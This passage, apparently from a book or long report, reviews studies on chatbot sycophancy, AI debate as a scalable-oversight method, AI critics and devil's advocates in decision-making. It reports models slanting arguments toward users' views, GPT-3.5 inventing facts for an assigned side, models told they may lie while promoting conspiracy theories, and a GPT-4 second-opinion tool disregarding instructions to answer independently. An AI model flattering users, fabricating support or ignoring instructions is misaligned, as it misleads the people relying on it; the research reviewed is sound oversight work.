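The default chatbot did badly in the number puzzle, but ordinary conversation with a model can move people away from their initial leanings, as it did in the experiment mentioned earlier from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, including dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much money to give a stranger.

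After reading a task, participants chose which of two options they were leaning towards. In the giving task, these were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident about their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The suggested opening message included the person's leaning, and most people sent it unedited.

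Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported that leaning than one that opposed it. This might push people further apart, so that those inclined to give money give more and those inclined to keep it give less.

People with opposite leanings moved closer together after using the ordinary chatbot. Without a chatbot, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. With it, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, and both sides moved by about the same amount. If the standard deviation in the savings task were $300, for example, the gap would shrink from about $310 to about $245. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened by a marginally significant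 amount in one task, where people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the person's view, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. With this chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The extra agreement therefore removed most of the benefit of talking to an AI but did not widen the gap. People also rated this chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that they like agreement only up to a point.

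Before publishing these results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers what they expected. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that talking to it would widen the gap. Only 10% expected the gap to narrow by as much as it did. The survey may have encouraged this mistake by asking about sycophancy first. Even so, the researchers' error shows the risk of inferring a chatbot's effect on people from the slant of its replies alone.

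A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since a generous person and a thrifty one may both be acting on their real preferences. The seven tasks with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, provide better evidence. On these, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one reduced it by 0.04 or 0.10, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Both chatbots also made people more certain of their answers, by about 0.15 standard deviations or slightly more, so the sycophantic one clearly raised people's confidence but may not have improved their accuracy much.

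GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o are no longer among the leading models, so Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and there has been no clear trend in slant since 2024.

### Why a slanted chatbot narrowed the gap

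People's choices moved closer together after conversations in which a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed them. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments are especially powerful, as they might be if people had already thought of the supporting ones. Each additional supporting argument was associated with a gap between choices about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing argument with a gap about 0.24 narrower. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

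These findings are compatible because the first concerns the balance of arguments and the second concerns the weight of each. The balance can shift when the number of arguments on each side changes, even if all the arguments carry equal weight.

Most of the arguments favoured people's own side, but people didn't follow the majority. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this is because users expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose a person has learned that chatbots usually give three arguments for whatever she is inclined to do and two against. If she gets three and two, she learns nothing about her plan from the count. She becomes more confident in the plan if she gets four and one, and less confident if she gets two and three. This lets her use the information in the replies without being misled by the usual slant. A chatbot that is more sycophantic than she is used to will still mislead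 her to some extent.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less, as expected if experience teaches people to discount praise, but frequent users may differ from others in many ways. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. It did not narrow more when conversations were longer or when the chatbot asked more questions. The result for questions is consistent with the weak results for Pip's questions in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment.

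Most of this evidence comes from comparing conversations that participants helped to shape. Someone who is already wavering may mention her doubts, and the chatbot may then expand on them, in which case the opposing arguments are partly a result of her change of mind. Conlon and Schwardmann reduce this problem by also looking at the first reply to the standard opening message, which most participants had not edited. Tasks with a more supportive first reply showed less convergence.

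The same account may explain why the default chatbot misled people in the number puzzle. A person who knows that chatbots praise everyone's ideas can discount the praise, but she has no reason to suspect that a chatbot chose 8-10-12 to suit her guess, because a sequence of numbers doesn't sound like flattery. The puzzle chatbot also wasn't allowed to reveal the answer, whereas a chatbot discussing a tax bill could help calculate the bill.

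This experiment is indirect evidence about the advice to ask for counterarguments, because nobody in it had to ask for them. Asking should shift the balance of arguments further against the user's leaning, and given these results, her choice would probably shift too. But people may discount objections they have requested, a possibility Conlon and Schwardmann did not test.

### When the advice contradicts a diagnosis

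Contradicting people can have a large effect on their choices even when the contradiction doesn't depend on whether they are right. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people without medical expertise read descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient they picked one of three diagnoses, heard a spoken AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written an explanation for every diagnosis in advance instead of using a live model, and the software played one that agreed with the participant in half of the 648 trials and one that disagreed in the other half.

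Participants switched diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference. On a seven-point scale, agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. The average drop was small because confidence moved in opposite directions in two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, and people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

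The lopsided change in confidence that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take as a sign of confirmation bias can arise without bias. They reason that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as she gains from agreement, but she can also switch her choice. Suppose she gives her first choice a 60% chance of being right and the other two 20% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to about 88%. If it recommends one of the others, she should switch and have about 54% confidence in her new choice. Her confidence therefore rises by 28 points after agreement and falls by 6 after contradiction.

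The people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed are a better test, since they can't have regained confidence by switching. They lost much less confidence than people gained when the AI agreed, which looks like bias. But they may also have been the people who trusted the AI least, and so had reason to react less.

The experiment can't show whether contradiction improved anyone's diagnosis, because the researchers had no medical training and did not score any diagnosis as correct. Suppose that 60 of 100 people start with the right diagnosis and an AI contradicts all 100, picking one of the other two diagnoses at random each time. If people switched just as readily when they were right as when they were wrong, about 27 of the 60 would abandon the right diagnosis. About 18 of the other 40 would also switch, nine of them to the right diagnosis, so the number of right answers would fall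 from 60 to 42.

### Criticism of a provisional decision

In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The AI was a simple text classifier, not a chatbot. After a participant picked a category, one version always highlighted the words that counted against that choice and suggested considering another, even when the classifier agreed with the participant. A second version recommended a category, and a third showed the evidence for and against all three.

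When the classifier was right 90% of the time, people who got recommendations made more accurate final decisions than people who got objections. When it was right 65% of the time, people who saw evidence on all sides did better than those who got objections. Constant opposition did help in some cases, such as when the better classifier got an item wrong and the person had started with the right answer. But people could sort about 80% of the items correctly without help, so about four in five objections would have opposed a correct answer.

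Chatbots can now explain an objection instead of highlighting words, and they can respond to a person's own reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* proposes that an AI should build on a user's own rationale, and reports a 2025 test of this idea. The 21 participants adjusted an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. One version of the AI commented on their written plans, using feedback the researchers had developed with GPT-4o, and the other recommended funds directly. The comments led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which version they preferred. With so few participants, the difference in portfolio quality is only suggestive.

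The most substantial test is a medical trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. One group of 43 doctors first worked on each case with ordinary resources such as medical reference sites. They wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Then they pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own diagnoses, listed where these agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both sets. The doctors could then revise their answers. Doctors in the other group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own.

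Doctors in the first group scored 75% on average before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps alone improved in 52 of the 146 cases and got worse in 12. Criticism of a provisional decision therefore helped about four times as often as it hurt, a much better ratio than one would expect if the AI had objected regardless of the truth. The model's own answers scored 87%, so it had something useful to contribute. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews research of this kind, notes that results vary between models and types of case, and warns that a plausible second opinion can also mislead a doctor.

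Everett and colleagues did not separate the criticism from the rest of the AI's help. A doctor who improved may have responded to an objection, or she may have copied a better diagnosis from the model's list. They also had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering.

The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. They did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points. One reason may be that the AI was less independent when it went second. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett and colleagues, explains that the model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. It evidently didn't do so. In a sample of cases where it had seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included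 all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not seen any answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. It also omitted the joint critique in 10% of the second-opinion cases.

A model that has read someone's decision may therefore repeat it, even when instructed to answer independently. Showing the doctor the model's view first avoids this, but that view may then sway her. She could avoid both problems by writing down her diagnosis, asking the model for its own without revealing hers, and comparing the two before asking for criticism. Everett and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

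## Whether people can tell a sound AI objection from an unsound one

A person who asks a model to disagree with her will get an objection whether she is right or wrong. Asking improves her judgement only if good objections change her mind more often than bad ones do. If she is usually right, a small difference may not be enough, because most of the objections will be to views that are correct.

Suppose she answers questions that have two possible answers and is right 70% of the time. After each answer, a model argues for the other one. She abandons a wrong answer with probability *a* and a right one with probability *b*. Her accuracy afterwards is

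0.7(1 − *b*) + 0.3*a*,

which is higher than 0.7 only if 0.3*a* is greater than 0.7*b*. She therefore has to be more than two and a third times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. If she abandons 60% of her wrong answers and 30% of her right ones, she is clearly responding to the quality of the objections, but her accuracy falls to 67%. If she abandons only 20% of her right answers, it rises to 74%.

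The condition is stricter when accuracy starts out higher, as with pushback on a model's answers. It is also stricter on questions with more than two possible answers, because some people who give up a wrong answer will switch to another wrong one.

### How people respond to a single opponent

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report figures for both rates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 Americans to judge whether claims about Covid-19 were true or false. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. After answering, participants spent three rounds with GPT-4o, which argued for a randomly chosen side, cited sources and replied to questions. In 223 sessions, it argued against the participant's answer, much as a chatbot would if asked for counterarguments.

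In those sessions, people abandoned 74.7% of their wrong answers and 50.7% of their right ones. They could evidently tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve their accuracy, which fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. At these rates, only people who start out right less than about 60% of the time would benefit. Someone who starts out right 70% of the time would drop to 57%.

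Opposition didn't cause all of this switching. When GPT-4o argued for the answer a person had already given, people still abandoned 10.4% of right answers and 18.9% of wrong ones.

When opposed, people with mainstream views abandoned 60.5% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell by 13 percentage points. Sceptics abandoned 39.1% of theirs, and their accuracy rose by almost six points. Perhaps the sceptics were more used to resisting confident claims about Covid-19, but with only 34 people in each group, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

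### Early experiments with both sides

One remedy is to have someone argue for each answer, so that a bad objection gets a reply. Most research on this method, called debate, comes from AI safety, where researchers want people to be able to supervise models that know more than they do.

The early results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments by professional writers, not AI. Each question was about a science fiction story of around 5,000 words and had one right and one wrong answer. Writers argued for each answer, using short passages from the story as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a reader chose the answer they had defended. Readers had 90 seconds with the story. They did better when they were also given the passages, but adding the arguments did not help any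 further.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help because they didn't respond to each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had writers rebut each argument and gave 16 carefully selected readers more time. With the passages alone, readers were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the arguments helped. The researchers had rated the arguments for the right answers as better on average, so the arguments apparently did differ in quality, but readers didn't benefit from the difference.

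Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested arguments from the model GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people each checked 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw passages from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5's case for each side, or its verdict with an explanation. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when GPT-3.5's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

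| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The verdict with an explanation | 87% | 35% |
| A case for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Compared with seeing a verdict, seeing a case for each side helped people by 21 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was wrong and hurt them by 14 points when it was right. At these rates, showing both sides is better overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was already right more often than that in 2023, and a more accurate model would make showing both sides even worse by comparison.

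In about 42% of the explanations Si and colleagues analysed, people explained their choices by saying which case seemed stronger. In another 27%, they said that both cases supported the same answer, which happened because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the side it was assigned. That failure was a useful clue, but readers wouldn't get it from a model that can write a fluent case for anything.

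GPT-3.5 also invented facts to support the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The case against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, but the case in favour repeated that he ranks third. A reader can't tell which is right from how convincing the two cases sound, but could check a list of managers by wins in seconds.

### When debate began to work

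*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clearly positive result with AI debaters and human judges. It also used questions about science fiction stories, but the judges never saw the stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had read the story, argued for different answers. They could quote from it, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 78% after hearing from a single adviser and 60% with no help.

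The debates and the single adviser's arguments had the same limit of 900 words in total, so the amount of text does not explain why judges did better with debates. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges' accuracy was low when it did. No opponent was there to point out what the adviser had left out.

Part of the 28-point gain over no help must come from seeing pieces of the story, since Parrish and colleagues' readers benefited from passages without any arguments. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct.

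When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the most convincing, AI judges became more accurate. Doing the same with single advisers made the judges less accurate, because the advisers gained more persuasiveness when they were wrong than when they were right. If people react the same way, better-written objections could make relying on a single opponent more harmful.

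Rahman and colleagues' participants also judged claims about Covid-19 after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. The switching rates in the table's second row are calculated from the study's published totals.

| | Abandoned wrong answers | Abandoned right answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model arguing against the person | 75% | 51% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Two models arguing both sides | 45% | 15% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

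Debate made people less willing to abandon their answers, whether right or wrong, but the effect was much larger for right answers. After debates, people were three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. At those rates, someone who starts out right 70% of the time would end up right about 73% of the time. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after sessions with one adviser, although they remained overconfident.

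No group reconsidered the claims without a debate, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again. GPT-4o also had relevant reference material for each claim, which gave the debater on the correct side real evidence to cite. Three rounds of debate took about 11 minutes per claim, which is longer than most people would spend on a passing doubt.

Debate seems to help when the arguments contain evidence that people lack and each side can point out what the other left out. It helps less when people can read the evidence themselves, as in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, or when neither side answers the other, as in the work by Si and colleagues. These conditions don't explain everything, since the rebuttals tested in 2022 also failed to help.

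People still don't seem to find it easy to recognise a falsehood by how a newer model argues for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several leading models. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the models promoting a theory as more informative and more collaborative than those arguing against it.

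The true side had some advantages. Arguing against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for them did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. But a person who asks a chatbot for counterarguments usually stops after the first side, and so never sees a correction.

### An assistant that is usually right

Many debate experiments compare debate with an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. People who ask a chatbot an ordinary question get its own answer, which is right much more often. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared two-sided arguments with this more realistic alternative.

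In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability that their answer was right, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read a model's arguments for both answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. They told participants only that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always correct.

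The final answers of people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but a test of whether the arguments improved accuracy found no significant effect. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

The arguments did help when GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Readers of both arguments also moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer overall, which hurt them on the many questions it had got right. Their Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). As with Si and colleagues' participants, hearing both sides helped people resist wrong answers but also made them trust right ones less.

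Some people caught GPT-3.5's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant correctly answered a question that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 simply gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions is a sensible test, but it will fail if the model is consistently wrong.

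The second, larger experiment tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes through their own research, without seeing opposing arguments. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions of the same kind. For each, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

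The lists made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. In both main groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

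If people weigh what they find correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, though even a careful researcher can be misled on a single question. Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers as confirmation bias, with people counting support for any part of its reasoning as support for its conclusion. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the material people could easily find on those may have been misleading. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so people still had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

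The lists may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested, which did not include debates with several turns, and that results may differ for experts or for answers that are easier to check. They also say the findings are little evidence about the prospects for supervising AI in general.

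Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The researchers suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If the researchers' explanation is right, people can meet the accuracy condition without judging any argument well, as long as they know when their confidence in their own answers is justified. Knowing this will help less as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

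### Objections people can check

Some objections are much easier to judge than others. A chatbot might tell the woman with the job offer that small companies often dismiss people at short notice, or that her contract lets this company dismiss her with a week's notice. She can't easily tell how much weight to give the general warning, but she can check the claim about her contract by reading it, and reject the objection if the clause isn't there.

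Checks of this kind lower *b*, the probability of abandoning a right answer. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time responds to a single opponent as Rahman and colleagues' participants did. She would be right as often after the exchange as before it if checking exposed a little over a third of the bad objections that would otherwise have persuaded her, as long as she never rejected a good objection by mistake.

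Critiques of a text or a computer program tend to contain checkable claims because they point to a particular fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a model's critiques to help them find flaws in written answers. People who had the critiques found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, without taking much longer. They also rated the answers lower.

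A lower rating, like a softer opinion, is hard to interpret. Almost any text has minor flaws, so a diligent critic can lower a reader's opinion of a good answer as well as a bad one. The reader can check whether a fault exists but still has to decide how much it matters. The woman might confirm that her contract has a one-week notice period and then give it too much weight, even though she could easily find another job.

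AI critics also report faults that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. But the models also reported nonexistent bugs, which could lead a person into a mistake she would otherwise have avoided. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

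An AI critic that lists more possible faults will usually catch more real ones but also raise more false ones. Suppose a document contains five mistakes. One critic lists four faults, three of them real, and another lists twelve, including all five real ones. A reader who can check each fault in a minute should prefer the longer list, because she can find all five mistakes in twelve minutes. If she can't check the faults and accepts them all, the longer list will lead her to make seven needless changes. Asking a model for "every possible objection" is therefore reasonable for a spreadsheet she can check, but riskier for a medical decision she doesn't understand.

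People seem to use evidence when it is available. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed the model Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts on factual claims and could open the documents behind each verdict. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right. People who also saw a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

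That is encouraging, but readers have to notice that an explanation is inadequate before they turn to the evidence. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. Easy access to the documents probably mattered too, since they cite earlier research in which people opened any of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

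### Letting the critic agree

A model that points to checkable faults may still be a poor critic if it has to object to everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics that could agree with the answer they reviewed. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it thought the answer was right and why. A weaker model then judged the answer. All the judges were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people.

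For comparison, Elasky and colleagues had the answering model defend its own answer without a critic. Adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings: Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested judged by a smaller one. In these pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about the same share of the right ones. In terms of the accuracy condition, *a* rose and *b* stayed about the same.

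When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections to right ones. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Someone who wants a model to check her work may therefore gain little by arguing with it after the first critique.

The critic did not help in the two pairings where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less for themselves when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The pairings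 that improved were also the most capable.

The experiment did not include a critic that always had to object, but an accurate text classifier helped people sort news items less when it constantly objected than when it simply gave recommendations. The woman could therefore ask the model to look for a serious mistake in her reasoning and to tell her if it finds none. A model that is free to agree may still do so just to please her, so she should also ask for the evidence behind its conclusion.

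## Devil's advocates in groups, human and AI

A chatbot that objects on request is a devil's advocate, a person or AI assigned to argue against a position regardless of what they believe. Committees and management teams gave people this role long before chatbots existed. Psychologists who studied the practice found that it seems to work less well than authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Chatbots may have the same weakness.

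### Structured conflict in human groups

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. Under the consensus method, members talked until they agreed. Under devil's advocacy, part of the group proposed a plan and the rest criticised it. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

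Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the advantage. Groups that argued produced significantly better work than their members did on average, so they seemed to make better use of their members' ability. This is a modest standard, since a group could meet it just by adopting its best member's plan.

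Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested groups in which each member had a unique clue and the group had to combine the clues to identify the best option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal friction.

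Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, nevertheless calls the evidence mixed and dependent on context. He describes a small forecasting experiment by Janet Sniezek in which students predicted a shop's sales. In one method, the group thought of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than its members' average estimate. This reduced the error by 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for ordinary discussion and 7.5% when the group chose its best member to decide. With only four groups of five students, the ranking could easily be due to chance, but the small improvement is a reminder that arguing both ways doesn't always help much.

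### The same arguments from an actor and a believer

Most of these studies compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which nobody had to object. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether someone assigned to object is as effective as someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were all written by the researchers. Two of the three agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some versions the third person argued for a high figure, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how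 many were their own and how many repeated what others had written.

The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, which is nearly the opposite of the technique's purpose. This can't be due to weak arguments, because the authentic dissenter used the same ones.

A second study, published in 2001, measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It compared an authentic dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the position he had to defend, one known to disagree with it, and one whose private view was unknown. The authentic dissenter outperformed all three. The result for the first advocate is the most surprising, since everybody knew he believed what he was saying. Being told to argue a position apparently weakened its effect even when the belief was real.

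Part of this may be sensible. Suppose the woman with the job offer has a well-informed friend who would object to 80% of bad job offers and 30% of good ones. If she thought the offer equally likely to be good or bad, her friend's objection should raise the chance that it is bad to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A devil's advocate objects to every offer, so his objection should leave her at 50%. That is no reason to discount his arguments too, and the same is true of objections requested from a chatbot. But Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted the devil's advocate's arguments as well.

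Nemeth gives another explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. No reply will change a devil's advocate's mind, so there is little point in working out a good one. People may also feel that they have dealt with the opposing view once a devil's advocate has presented it.

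In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied how groups look for evidence by putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option from the start, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement again did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from favouring information that supported their preferred option. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because groups that are less sure of a choice have more reason to look at evidence against it.

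This comparison is less controlled than Nemeth's. A person who really prefers another option may know different facts, argue with more conviction and persist longer, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates and could identify the best one only by combining what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate.

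### What changes when the advocate is a machine

Groups have good reasons to give the role to an AI. A person who keeps objecting may become unpopular or worry about her place in the group, and a junior employee who contradicts her manager may risk her career. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, and it can argue fluently for a side that no one present supports, though its objections are often generic.

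But everyone knows the model is objecting because someone told it to, which is also what made human role-players less effective. People also tend to think an AI can't change its position, so arguing with it seems as pointless as arguing with Nemeth's role-playing devil's advocate.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without threatening anyone's place in the group. It is plausible that the model wouldn't threaten anyone's place, but doubtful that its viewpoints would be genuine, because a model that argues against whatever the majority thinks would have argued the reverse if the majority had been on the other side.

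How much this matters depends on why human devil's advocates are less effective. A model can do better if the problem is that they argue half-heartedly, but a better speech won't help much if listeners discount anything said on assignment. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating Nemeth's experiment with the same text attributed to four sources: a person who believes it, a person assigned to argue it, an AI told to object, and an AI that raised the objection when asked for its own view.

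### Predicting who will reoffend

Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of AI devil's advocates in groups, using GPT-3.5. Their 350 participants formed 120 groups, which started with three people each. The groups read short profiles of real defendants, with details such as age, race, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

Each participant first made a prediction alone. Everyone then saw the prediction of a conventional statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat, and voted. The researchers had removed Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences from RiskComp's training data to make it less accurate for that group. It was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for those defendants.

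The participants had reason to overrate RiskComp. It was right in six of the eight practice cases, which did not include the unfamiliar kind of defendant. In the eight cases that counted, it was right 62.5% of the time on the six familiar ones and 37.5% on the two unfamiliar ones, or about four and a half times out of eight. An advocate that opposed every recommendation would therefore have been right in about 44% of cases, far more often than if RiskComp had been a good adviser.

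Some groups had no advocate. The others had one of four kinds, which differed in what they attacked and how:

- *Target.* The advocate argued either against RiskComp's prediction or against the one that most of the group had made at first.
- *Style.* A static advocate posted three short criticisms at the start and then fell silent. An interactive one read each message, checked whether it gave a reason for the targeted prediction, and questioned that reason if it did.

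Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). On a case that about half the groups get right, that is roughly seven percentage points, or one more correct answer in every 14 or 15 cases. The p-value was 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of four advocates with the control group.

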